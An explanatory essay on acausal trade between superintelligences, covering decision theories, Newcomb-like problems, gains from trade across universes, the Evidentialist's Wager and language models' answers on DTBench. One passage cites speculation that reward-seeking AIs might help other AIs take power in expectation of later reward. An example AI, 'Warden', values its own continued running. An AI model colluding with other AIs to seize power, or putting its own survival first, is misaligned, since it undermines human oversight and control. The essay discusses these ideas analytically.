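# Whether advanced AI systems would engage in acausal trade, and when its costs would exceed its gains

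## What is acausal trade?

Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents that have no causal contact. Neither agent can send the other a message, deliver anything to it, punish it for cheating or check that it exists. Each agent does something the other values, because it predicts that the other is doing the same in return. The two might live in regions of space so far apart that light from one never reaches the other, or in separate universes, if other universes exist. The idea grew out of decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Humans would struggle to trade this way because they know so little about agents they cannot observe, so most discussion concerns superintelligences, which are AI systems far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task.

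It is odd that an agent could gain from a partner it cannot influence. The same oddity appears even in a game with two players and four outcomes.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a copy

Two players sit in separate rooms. Each chooses once, without any contact, to cooperate or to defect, and the money each receives depends on both choices. The amounts here are the ones that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, gave for the game:

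| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets $3, B gets $3 | A gets $0, B gets $5 |
| A defects | A gets $5, B gets $0 | A gets $1, B gets $1 |

A cares only about A's own money. If B cooperates, A gets $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays A more in both cases, so game theorists say that it *dominates* cooperating. B can reason in the same way, so both defect and get $1 each, although they could have had $3 each. The dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, not their size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, it arises whenever a lone defector does best, followed by two cooperators, then two defectors, then a lone cooperator. There is no second round, so neither player can reward or punish the other later.

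In a variant of this case, B is an exact copy of A, with the same brain and memories, and faces the same choice in an identical room. If both decide deterministically, they will make the same choice, so the two outcomes in the table where their choices differ cannot occur. Whether this should change A's choice depends on the decision theory A follows.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. A's choice has no effect on the copy, so a CDT agent assigns the same probability, *p*, to the copy cooperating whichever option it considers. Cooperating is worth 3*p* dollars on average, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + *p* dollars more, whatever *p* is. The CDT agent and its copy both defect, and each gets $1.

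Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected outcome, treating the act itself as evidence about what will happen. An EDT agent considers how likely the copy is to cooperate if A cooperates and if A defects. For an exact copy those probabilities are 1 and 0, so cooperating is worth $3, defecting is worth $1, and the EDT agent cooperates. If the copy is imperfect and makes the same choice as A with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* dollars and defecting is worth 5(1 − *q*) + *q* dollars. An EDT agent therefore cooperates if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%, and defects if it is below.

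The case for CDT starts from the fact that two events can be correlated without either causing the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". The case for EDT is that a pair of EDT copies earns three times as much money as a pair of CDT copies.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969 and which has a predictor in place of the copy. A player sees two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the player would take both. A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can no longer affect their contents. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box because doing so is strong evidence that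 the million is inside. David Lewis pointed out that this problem closely resembles the dilemma with a similar player, in which each player's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. Philosophers remain split. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which about 30% of professional philosophers favored taking both boxes and about 20% favored taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor taking both. By 2020 the figures for all philosophers surveyed were 39% and 31%.

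### From copies to strangers

Nobody meets an exact copy of themselves, so the argument is only interesting if it also applies to agents who are less alike. Hofstadter tried to extend it to people who are alike only in being rational. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each for one letter, C or D, which he would play against each of the other nineteen at the stakes in the table above. Each would get $57 if everyone sent C and $19 if everyone sent D. He told them not to consult one another and to care only about their own winnings.

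Hofstadter argued that similar reasoners facing the same problem should expect to choose alike, and so should cooperate (C) rather than defect (D). If reasoning alone settles the question, everyone will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. The only possible results are then all C and all D, and everyone does better under all C. He called thinkers *superrational* if they reason this way, expect the others to do so, and expect the others to expect this too.

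Fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty friends defected, earning $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on how cooperation wins in the repeated game, defected without hesitation. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's argument: one had flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. The result does not refute the argument, which concerns players who all accept it, but it shows that this condition is hard to meet, since even clever players who all knew the rules chose differently.

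Gary Drescher developed the idea further in his book *Good and Real* (2006), basing his version on similarity between the agents. Oesterheld, who follows him in much of this, describes players who are nearly copies of each other. One has lost a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third received the letter in a different font. These differences don't affect the players' reasoning, so each player's choice remains strong evidence about the others' choices. Further differences weaken that evidence but don't necessarily eliminate it. Oesterheld doubts that real people are often similar enough. If he received Hofstadter's letter, he would not be nearly certain that the others would choose as he did.

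In acausal trade, the agents need not be copies or near-copies, they may want entirely different things, and neither has any direct evidence that the other exists. Suppose one agent's goals need a lot of time but little space, while another's need a lot of space but little time. The first agent is somewhere vast but short-lived, where it can do little for its own goals but a lot for the other's. The second is somewhere small but long-lived, where the reverse is true. If each served the other's goals, both would do better than if each pursued its own. But since the first agent has never observed the second, it has to infer from its general picture of the world that agents with such goals probably exist somewhere, and that some of them are reasoning about agents like itself. This inference is easier in what writers on the subject call a *large world*, a universe or multiverse so big that it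 holds many civilisations which can never affect each other.

Many informal accounts tie acausal trade to a third decision theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its own situation. In the standard example, a near-perfect predictor tells an agent how it will respond to a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the predictor will ask the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor will pay the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. Paying now brings the agent nothing, so an agent that reasons from what it currently knows will refuse, even if it follows EDT. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

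The difference matters for trade because information can remove a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a game like Hofstadter's in which a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions reads a player's card and reveals that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. An EDT agent then no longer has a reason to cooperate, since its own choice gives it almost no new evidence about the others. If the postal worker tells everyone the same thing, nearly everyone defects, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. The players would have avoided this outcome if they had all decided beforehand to cooperate regardless of what they heard.

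### Reciprocity and correlation

Writers on acausal trade often conflate two mechanisms that could make it work, reciprocity and correlation. In reciprocity, an agent helps because it predicts that its partner will help only if the agent does. In correlation, an agent helps because its own helping is evidence that its partner helps too.

Acausal trade is reciprocal, like ordinary trade, but each agent predicts what the other would do instead of observing it. The philosopher Peter Danielson stated a rule for this kind of reciprocity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports under the name "reciprocal cooperation": cooperate if the other player would cooperate if you did and would defect if you did not; otherwise, defect. To follow it, each agent needs a model of the other, such as a copy of its source code, that is detailed enough to predict its choice in either case. But agent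 A's choice then depends on a prediction of agent B's, which depends on a prediction of A's, and so on without end. Researchers have found ways to avoid this regress for some computer programs.

The rule is also less cooperative than it looks. Danielson wrote a program that approximates it, and the program defects against a player that cooperates unconditionally and earns more money by doing so. An agent that helps everyone gives nobody a reason to help it, so reciprocity requires help to be conditional.

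An agent that relies on correlation doesn't need this modelling. It reasons that because it is about to help and resembles certain other agents, they are probably about to help too. The extended form of this reasoning, in which an agent cooperates with distant agents without modelling any of them individually, is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

Reciprocity and similarity can each support acausal trade without the other. Reciprocity could support a trade between A and an alien mind that works nothing like A's, if each can read the other's source code. Reciprocity cannot operate between A and a near-copy that has no model of A and has never considered A in particular, because the near-copy's choice does not depend on any prediction about A. But A's own choice is still good evidence of what the near-copy will do. In practice, the two mechanisms can be hard to separate.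 As Oesterheld observes, if two agents each adopt a policy of mirroring the other, the policy itself creates a correlation between their choices, and superrationality can be regarded as the special case of acausal trade in which the correlation already exists. It is still useful to ask which mechanism an argument relies on, because the difficulty of modelling a partner is a serious obstacle to reciprocity but hardly affects trade based on correlation.

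### What a trade needs

An acausal trade of the reciprocal kind can go ahead only under four conditions.

- A suitable partner has some probability of existing. The agent cannot look for one, so the probability has to come from its theories about how large the universe is and what kinds of minds arise in it. A low probability does not rule a trade out, but it lowers the price worth paying.
- Each side can predict the other. This includes predicting whether the other makes trades of this sort at all. If one agent is too simple to foresee what the other would do, or would defect regardless, the more capable one will foresee that and keep its resources.
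- Each side has something to offer. It must be able to do something in its own region that the partner values, at a cost smaller than the value of what comes back. A very weak agent may have nothing worth a strong agent's attention.
- Each side cares about what happens elsewhere. The payment takes place in the partner's region, so an agent whose goals concern only its own surroundings cannot be paid.

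Humans often meet the last condition, which some people find the strangest. They give money to relieve suffering in countries they will never visit, and they wish that people long dead had suffered less.

The conditions describe the pure case, in which neither agent can ever check on the other. If one agent lives in the other's future and can read the historical record, it can see whether the earlier agent did its part, and only the earlier agent has to predict. This arrangement is much easier to accept because one side of it relies on ordinary causation, so examples like it can make acausal trade seem less strange than it is.

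### Defecting at the last moment

In an acausal trade, an agent's distant partner acts on a prediction of what the agent will finally do, not on what the agent promises or initially intends. A good predictor foresees a change of mind, so it treats an agent that would keep its resources at the last moment like any other defector and gives it nothing. This is true even though no court would enforce the trade and the partner would never find out about the defection. Hofstadter makes a similar point about players who resolve to abide by the roll of a die and then ignore a bad roll. In his view, they never made the decision they claimed to have made.

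An agent can trade acausally only if it is still willing to cooperate when it has to do its part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect an agent to carry out an intention once it would benefit from ignoring it. It finds conditional strategies more convincing when the question is how to design an agent that will do well against many opponents. A designer can build in a fixed procedure, and an agent with such a procedure does better among others that can inspect it than an agent that decides afresh each time.

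A defender of CDT can accept all of this and still defect. The partner has already made its prediction, or is making it where the agent can't affect it. The agent will get the benefit if the partner predicted cooperation and won't if it predicted defection, so in either case cooperating gives something up for nothing. It may have been better to be the kind of agent that cooperates, but cooperating now won't change the prediction.

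Hofstadter anticipated this reply and answered it with an analogy. Suppose a pile of sealed envelopes holds other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. Someone who has written 49 spots the mistake and corrects it to 39. The correction doesn't change the answers in the envelopes, but it does change the person's estimate of what they are. In the same way, a superrational player who switches from defecting to cooperating revises an estimate of what the other players chose, without claiming any power over the past. The CDT defender will agree about the estimate but deny that improving one's estimate of a fixed fact is a reason to give up money.

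At this point the argument is about CDT and its rivals rather than trade, and experiment will not settle it. When an EDT agent cooperates with its copy and collects $3, a CDT theorist will reply that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that defecting would have paid $5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Oesterheld quotes, made the general point that the theories agree about what follows from the act the agent performs and disagree only about what would have followed from the acts it did not perform.

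## What could a superintelligence gain from trading with agents it can never meet?

A superintelligence that controls everything within its reach may still want things beyond that reach, and trade is a way to get distant resources used for its goal. How much it could gain depends on how quickly the value of a goal rises with the resources spent on it, and on what each universe is good at producing.

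### Diminishing returns

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are in separate universes with 1 unit of resources each. A wants one good and B wants another, and each values its own good in both universes. Within each universe, the value of a good is the square root of the resources spent on it, so a quarter of a unit produces half as much value as a full unit.

If each AI spends everything on its own good, A gets √1 = 1 from its own universe and nothing from B's, and B does equally well. If both split their resources evenly between the two goods, A gets √0.5 ≈ 0.71 from each universe, or about 1.41 in total. A gives up 0.29 at home and receives 0.71 from B's universe.

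The result changes with the shape of the returns:

| Value of spending *x* units on a good | Each AI acts alone | Both split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + 1000*x*) in each universe | 6.91 | 12.43 |
| √*x* in each universe | 1 | 1.41 |
| *x* in each universe (linear) | 1 | 1 |
| *x*² in each universe | 1 | 0.5 |
| √*x*, where *x* is the total over both universes | 1 | 1 |

The logarithm flattens out faster than the square root, so the AIs give up less by sharing, and each gains 80% instead of 41%. Treutlein (2023) finds the same ordering in a formal bargaining model in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The AIs gain nothing by sharing if returns are linear, and they lose by sharing if returns are increasing, because each then does best by concentrating on one good.

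The last row of the table covers an AI whose returns diminish in the total amount of its good that exists anywhere. To this AI, a unit produced far away is worth no more than another unit at home, so the split gains nothing. If an AI wants a million paperclips to exist somewhere, and they already do, an offer of more paperclips gives it no reason to trade. Treutlein's model excludes such goals by assuming that each universe contributes separately to an agent's total.

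With square-root returns, the gain also grows with the number of partners. If a hundred AIs in a hundred universes each spend 0.01 units on each of a hundred goods, every AI gets 100 × √0.01 = 10, ten times what it would get alone.

Oesterheld gives a more concrete case, in which an agent that cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with very little suffering left. It can do 1 unit of good by its own values, or use the same effort to produce 100 units for agents that value happy lives, art and science. Elsewhere, an agent that wants its world to be interesting has almost run out of ways to make it more so, but that world contains a lot of suffering that would be easy to relieve. Each agent can do little more for its own values in its own world but could do a lot for the other's.

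Both sides can gain from trade even if only one has diminishing returns. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of resources and values spending on her goal linearly, while Bob has 5 units and gets √(2*x*) from *x* units spent on his goal in each universe. Acting alone, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10 ≈ 3.16. If each instead spends 2 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets 2 + 2 = 4. Bob loses little by moving his last 3 units to Alice's goal, and he gains more from the first 2 units Alice spends on his.

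### When both goals are linear

Gaining from trade is harder when both agents have linear goals. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants as many paperclips as possible and a king in another universe who wants as many staples as possible, each with a hundred tons of steel. Every ton the queen turns into staples is a ton of paperclips lost, so any bargain that helps one ruler hurts the other. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible, such as making the same citizens both happy and virtuous.

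Linear goals may nevertheless be common among agents with enormous resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues this for people made extremely rich by superintelligent AI. They would quickly satisfy any desire with diminishing returns, so they would spend most of their wealth on any linear desires they had. People without linear desires might also end up with fewer resources, because they would be less willing to trade secure resources nearby for larger but riskier ones further out in space. Forethought is very unsure what preferences people will have by then. The argument about spending also applies to an AI that has both linear goals and goals with diminishing returns, and an AI built to maximise a quantity would have a linear goal from the start.

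Two AIs with linear goals can still gain from trade if their universes are suited to different things. For example, suppose one agent needs time and the other needs space. Each has an even chance of being in a universe rich in time or one rich in space, independently of the other. A universe that suits an agent's goal can produce 10 units of value for it, and one that doesn't can produce only 1.

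If each agent serves only its own goal, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 units. If both instead follow the policy of serving whichever goal their own universe suits, the time-loving agent gets 10 units from each of the two universes that is rich in time. It can then expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 units, and so can the space-loving agent.

The policy can leave one agent with nothing. If both universes are rich in time, for example, both agents serve the time-loving agent's goal and not the space-loving agent's. But a space-loving agent in a universe rich in time doesn't know which kind of universe its partner is in, so it gives up 1 unit for an even chance of 10. If it knew that its partner's universe was also rich in time, it would have no reason to go through with the trade unless it followed UDT and kept to the policy that looked best beforehand.

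The blog post *Universes can specialize* extends this reasoning to a multiverse. It assumes a linear goal and argues that some other universes, perhaps with no atoms in them, would be far better places to pursue that goal than ours. Our universe would have its own strengths, so its inhabitants should fill it with whatever it produces most efficiently for the agents willing to trade, and rely on those agents to do the same. The post calls the gains "astronomical" and argues that specialisation matters more than sharing resources within each universe.

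Two specialists gave the author brief, informal reactions. Anthony DiGiovanni thought that people working on the subject already accepted the idea as a baseline. Emery Cooper agreed that universes with different laws of physics might specialise a lot, but expected goods that satisfy several value systems at once to matter a lot too.

The size of these gains depends on which other universes exist. If the large world is just more space with the same physics, distant regions probably differ much less in what they can produce. An agent may also be better at serving its own goal than at serving anyone else's, which would reduce the gains. Oesterheld notes that the queen may already excel at making paperclips and may not know exactly what the king wants. But he thinks agents rarely have such a strong advantage, because agents with different goals often need the same all-purpose resources, such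 as money and political influence. A linear agent gains from specialisation only if its universe is relatively better suited to someone else's goal than to its own.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Linear agents can also gain even if their universes are identical, because they may all place some small value on the same thing, besides the goods that only they want. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Everyone values the shared good a thousand times less than simulations of themselves.

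Each person acting alone chooses the simulations and gets 1 unit of value. If everyone switches to the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies' worth, valued at a thousandth of a unit per galaxy, for a total of 1,000 units. The switch breaks even at a thousand participants, and every further participant adds to the gain.

Forethought contrasts this with trade over goods that only one side wants. Suppose one galaxy's owner cares about pleasure and another's cares about freedom. At best, they could build a society that is nearly perfect by both standards in both galaxies, which would only double the value each gets. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist. This limit applies when places suit everyone's goals equally, unlike in the time and space example, where a partner's universe can be ten times better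 for an agent's goal than the agent's own.

It is less clear that superintelligences would have a shared good to produce. Forethought writes mostly about people, who have much in common. It suggests that civilisations capable of acausal cooperation might all value things like survival, growth and knowledge, but an AI that cares only about paperclips values none of these for its own sake. Agents with identical goals would also gain nothing from trade, because they would produce the same things without it. The gain is largest for agents that differ in what they want most but agree on something they want less.

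### How many partners might there be?

A large world may contain a great many superintelligences. Greater intelligence helps an agent achieve almost any goal, such as making paperclips, curing diseases or proving theorems, so agents with very different goals all have reason to become more intelligent or to build something that is. If the world contains enough civilisations, many superintelligences will arise even if only a small fraction of civilisations produce one. A superintelligence also has evidence that humans lack, because its own existence shows that such minds can arise.

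A superintelligence could trade with many agents at once instead of picking out a single partner. It could form a probability distribution over other agents' goals and do small favours for many of those agents, putting more effort into goals that are more likely to belong to a willing partner. In return, it would expect favours from agents that gave some weight to goals like its own.

Large numbers make it likely that partners exist, but they don't determine how much an agent gains. Treutlein's model shows why. When an agent decides to help a partner's goal, other agents of its own kind elsewhere are presumably making the same decision, and each of them gives up something that the agent values. With a large population, the trade is worthwhile only if

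(share of partners) × (gain from each partner) ≥ (share of the agent's own kind) × (loss from each of them).

The total number of agents appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If 10% of the relevant agents are partners and 90% are of the agent's own kind, each partner has to return at least nine times what each member of the agent's kind gives up, however large the world is.

The number of possible goals is a problem too. Commenters on the blog post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objected that there are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, and that those wanting any particular favour might be a vanishingly small fraction of them. Other agents might want the opposite, so an AI that helped one group would be working against another. The objection is strongest for odd, specific favours. It is weaker for widely useful goods and for goals that many civilisations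 would reach independently, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how common those are.

### Who expects such trade to happen?

Some advocates predict from these arguments that superintelligences would tend to engage in acausal trade, since they probably exist in large numbers and could gain from it. Treutlein is more cautious. He thinks acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems, which leaves open whether they would choose it.

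In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson (2026) notes that Earth appears to be just short of the point at which a civilisation could commit itself to lasting deals. A simulation of this period would show who ends up with power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. Anyone planning acausal trades would want that information. Davidson expects that even someone who ran the simulation for entertainment would sell the results to neighbours interested in trading.

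Davidson said in the discussion below the post that he was not "very sure" of this. He expects at least some trade because it doesn't require every superintelligence to agree about decision theory, only some powerful agents to follow a theory that leads them to trade. EDT and UDT both seem at first sight to recommend it, and he thinks even a CDT agent might trade through simulations.

A commenter replied that no existing decision theory is sound enough to support much confidence, and that decision theorists didn't consider the updateless approach for the field's first fifty years. The commenter also listed more practical ways for trade to fail, including high transaction costs and having nothing the other side wants. Others questioned the idea of selling information. They argued that people produce a lot of information that would be useful to someone else and never sell it, and that a simulation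 edited to be entertaining would be a poor guide to how civilisations usually turn out. Davidson's argument makes it plausible that traders would want simulations like this one, but it assumes that traders exist, so it is weak evidence that trade happens.

*Universes can specialize* makes the bolder prediction that if people mostly get acausal trade right, they will use most of this universe for whatever it is comparatively good at producing. When asked why acausal cooperation should be feasible at all, the author declined to argue the point and instead listed four researchers who seemed to take it seriously, but wasn't certain about all four. The author also accepted that readers could treat the whole post as conditional on such cooperation working.

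*Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that such trades could become a major feature of future civilisations if most future minds are digital. Many of those minds would be copies or close variants of one another, and a mind can easily predict its own copy. But the similarity that makes copies easy to predict also means they often have little to trade. Two copies of an AI that wants paperclips anywhere in the multiverse will both make paperclips with or without a deal. Copies gain from cooperating if each cares about its own situation, as in a prisoner's dilemma where each player wants money for itself. Otherwise, the best partners are minds similar enough to predict but with goals different enough that they have something to exchange.

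### Differences in power

Suppose A has 100 units of resources and B has 1, again with square-root returns in each universe. Acting alone, A gets a value of 10 and B gets 1. If A spends 5 units on B's goal and B spends half a unit on A's, A gets √95 + √0.5 ≈ 10.45 and B gets √0.5 + √5 ≈ 2.94. The trade nearly triples B's value but raises A's by less than 5%.

A couldn't have gained much more on any terms. Even if B handed over everything, A would gain only 1 unit of value, or 10%. If A had a million units, it would get 1,000 units of value on its own, and B could add at most 0.1%. Working out what B wants could easily use up more value than that.

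An agent whose universe is worse at producing everything can still be a useful trading partner if it has a comparative advantage. Suppose the queen's universe can turn its resources into 4 paperclips or 8 staples, and the king's can produce only 2 paperclips or 1 staple. On their own, the queen gets 4 paperclips and the king gets 1 staple. If the king makes only paperclips and the queen puts a quarter of her resources into staples, she gets 3 + 2 = 5 paperclips and he gets 2 staples.

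A very capable agent can also be hard to help. Oesterheld describes a civilisation of mathematicians who want only new and interesting mathematical knowledge and are better at finding it than anyone else in the multiverse. Other agents can't help them by sending a theorem they would soon have proved themselves. He also imagines a species that cares only about its own members, who can't exist under the physical laws of other universes. Agents in those universes can't help that species, however many resources they have. A superintelligence could be similarly hard to help if it could get nearly everything its goal required in its own universe.

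An AI would have little reason to trade if it were certain of being far more powerful than everyone else, but it is hard to see how it could be certain. It could completely control its own universe without knowing how large or well supplied the others are, and even if it ranks first in everything it can observe, it may be quite ordinary compared with agents elsewhere. An AI that did hold much more than any single partner could still gain from trading with a large number of them.

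Controlling its own universe may also help an AI get better terms. *Universes can specialize* gives the example of a distant agent, Alice, who would pay a lot to have a particular QR code placed somewhere in this universe. If many agents here could make the code and were willing to trade, competition would drive the price down to the cost of making it. An AI that controlled the whole universe would have no such competitors, so it could hold out for a larger share of what the code was worth to Alice.

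## Would an advanced AI have the goals and the decision theory that such trade requires?

Even with a lot to offer and many possible partners, an AI has reason to trade acausally only if it values something that happens where its partner is and treats its own choice as relevant to what the partner does. An AI can meet either requirement without the other. For example, it could care about every universe but follow causal decision theory, or follow evidential decision theory but care only about its own memory chips.

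### Goals that reach beyond the AI's own region

Suppose three AI systems can each spend 1 unit of resources on something a distant partner values. To set decision theory aside for now, suppose each AI is sure that the partner will spend 100 units on the AI's goal if the AI spends that unit, and nothing otherwise.

Of Tally, Warden and Gardener, only Gardener gains from the trade. Tally wants the number in its own reward register to be as high as possible. The partner could fill a galaxy with registers showing enormous numbers, but none of them would be Tally's. Warden wants to keep running and to protect one particular star system. The partner can't defend that system, and Warden has no use for a well-protected replica. Gardener wants as many forests as possible to exist, no matter where they are. With its 100 units, the partner will grow about a hundred times as much forest as Gardener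 could grow with the 1 unit it gives up.

A small change in a goal can move an AI from one group to the other. If Tally cared about the registers of all its copies, including those in other universes, a distant partner could offer it something it valued. Gardener would still trade if it valued distant forests only 2% as much as local ones, because the partner's 100 units would be worth 2 units to it, twice what it gave up. At 1%, it would neither gain nor lose. An AI with several goals could therefore trade for the sake of one minor goal that applied everywhere.

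AIs that care only about themselves may still do things that look like acausal trade. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses AIs that seek reward or similar kinds of success, and speculates that some might help other AIs take power because they expect those AIs to reward them later. That payment could motivate an AI that cares only about itself because it would arrive by ordinary causal means, whereas a payment that stays in another universe could not.

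### Why a CDT agent declines

Now suppose that Gardener follows CDT and is no longer sure what the partner will do. As with the copy in the prisoner's dilemma, its choice doesn't change the probability *p* that the partner will grow forests worth *V*. Helping is worth *pV* − 1 and refusing is worth *pV*, so refusing is always better by 1. Raising the offer from a hundred forests to a trillion would increase both values equally. The exception is an AI that thinks it may be a simulation whose behaviour the partner will reward, because its choice could then cause the reward.

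A CDT agent may nevertheless want to replace its own decision theory. Suppose that on Monday it learns that a predictor will inspect its code on Tuesday and set up Newcomb's problem for Wednesday. If it does nothing, it will take both boxes and get $1,000. If it rewrites itself on Monday so that it will take only the opaque box, the predictor will see this in the code and put $1 million in that box. Rewriting itself causes the agent to end up richer, so it is the right choice under CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* is named after the agent that a CDT agent would write if it expected the new agent to face Newcomb's problem.

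The new agent doesn't cooperate with everyone, though. Suppose another predictor inspected the code on Sunday and has already filled a different pair of boxes. The CDT agent can't change their contents on Monday, so it will write a successor that takes one box from the Tuesday predictor and both from the Sunday predictor. It will do this even if the Sunday predictor foresaw the rewriting.

This limit excludes almost all acausal trade. A CDT agent has reason to make itself cooperative only towards agents whose predictions come after the change and depend on it. These might include future agents in its own world that can read its code or the historical record. A civilisation in another universe bases its predictions on general reasoning about what kinds of AI exist, and the agent's rewriting of itself has no effect on that reasoning, whenever it happens. An EDT agent might rewrite itself because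 doing so would be evidence that similar AIs elsewhere were doing the same, but a CDT agent doesn't count such evidence as a reason to act.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

An AI might also be unsure which decision theory is correct. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruistic agent with this uncertainty should typically act as EDT recommends, even if it thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be right.

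Their main example is Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease in place of money. Box A always holds one dose. Box B, which is opaque, holds ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take only B, and none otherwise. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only B. Under EDT, if the predictor is practically perfect, taking only B saves nine more lives than taking both (ten rather than one).

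Suppose the agent gives EDT a 1% chance of being correct and CDT 99%, and weights the lives at stake accordingly. Taking one box scores 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 and taking both scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so it should take both. But in a large world, many similar agents face similar choices, and this agent's decision is evidence about theirs. EDT counts the lives that all of them save. CDT counts only the lives the agent itself affects. If all the agents choose alike, the comparison changes quickly:

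| Agents choosing alike | Weighted case for one box | Weighted case for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 0.99 |

The correlation can be much weaker than this. If each of a million other agents is only 0.1 percentage points more likely to take one box when this agent does, the case for one box still comes to about 90.

The same reasoning applies to trade. In the earlier example with square-root returns, two AIs that shared their resources each lost 0.29 at home but gained 0.41 overall. If there are many such pairs and all of them decide alike, sharing produces a gain of 0.41 for every pair under EDT, but a single loss of 0.29 under CDT. An AI that gave EDT a 1% chance of being correct would share once there were more than about 70 pairs. However, the wager only leads an agent to do what EDT recommends, which may be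 not to trade. If the partners are too few compared with the agent's own kind, a larger world strengthens the case against trading.

The wager requires altruism because an agent that cared only about its own doses would give no weight to anyone else's. An AI would need a goal like Gardener's. MacAskill and colleagues say the argument also works for an agent unsure whether to follow CDT or functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, a close relative of UDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs.

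### Is it right to hedge?

The most direct objection to the wager is that an agent should follow whichever decision theory is correct. If that is CDT, an agent that takes one box loses a dose of the cure, whatever its doubts about CDT. MacAskill and colleagues reply by imagining a book from the future that costs $5 and settles beyond doubt which theory is correct. With lives at stake, reading it before choosing seems sensible. But under each theory taken alone, the $5 is wasted, because an agent that already follows the correct theory would make the same choice without the book.

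They also compare two cases that differ only in what the boxes hold. In the first, taking one box gains a million doses by EDT's reckoning and costs a stick of gum by CDT's. In the second, it gains a stick of gum by EDT's reckoning and costs a million doses by CDT's. Most readers will want to take one box in the first case and both in the second, though each theory gives the same advice in both cases. In an experiment they ran with others, people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT. This supports the claim that people hedge, but it is weaker evidence that they are right to hedge.

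Hedging also requires a common scale. The table counts a saved life the same whether the agent's choice *causes* the rescue or is *evidence* of it. MacAskill and colleagues propose a way to make this comparison, but a critic can deny that the two quantities belong on one scale. Without a common scale, there is no basis for saying that the stakes are higher for EDT.

Very small credences cause a different problem. The paper states its principle for cases where the agent's credences in the two theories "aren't very different", but the same arithmetic applies when they are. With enough correlated agents, a one-in-a-billion credence in EDT would outweigh near certainty in CDT. If an agent accepted this, any far-fetched theory with large enough stakes could determine its choices, including one on which its choice is evidence that distant agents do the opposite. If the universe is infinite, both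 options may come with infinitely many lives saved, and subtracting one total from the other gives no answer. The paper acknowledges that the infinite case raises further issues and discusses them separately.

The wager also requires an agent that is uncertain about decision theory, since an AI that followed CDT without ever questioning it would have nothing to hedge. How AI systems reason about these problems therefore matters, and researchers have begun to test this in language models.

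### What language models answer

In 2024 Oesterheld and several co-authors released a dataset, now known as DTBench, of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. 407 of them have correct answers and test understanding, for example by asking what CDT would recommend in a given situation. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box. Random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right.

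The main finding in 2024 was that models that understood decision theory better also favoured EDT more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in the company's recent models. Their understanding of decision theory and their agreement with EDT both rose when they spent more computation on their answers.

The models that seem to favour EDT may actually favour FDT, because the two theories give the same answer to most of the attitude questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed FDT in 10 of those. Anthropic had no expert labels for FDT's recommendations, so these counts rely on the model's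 own account of the theory.

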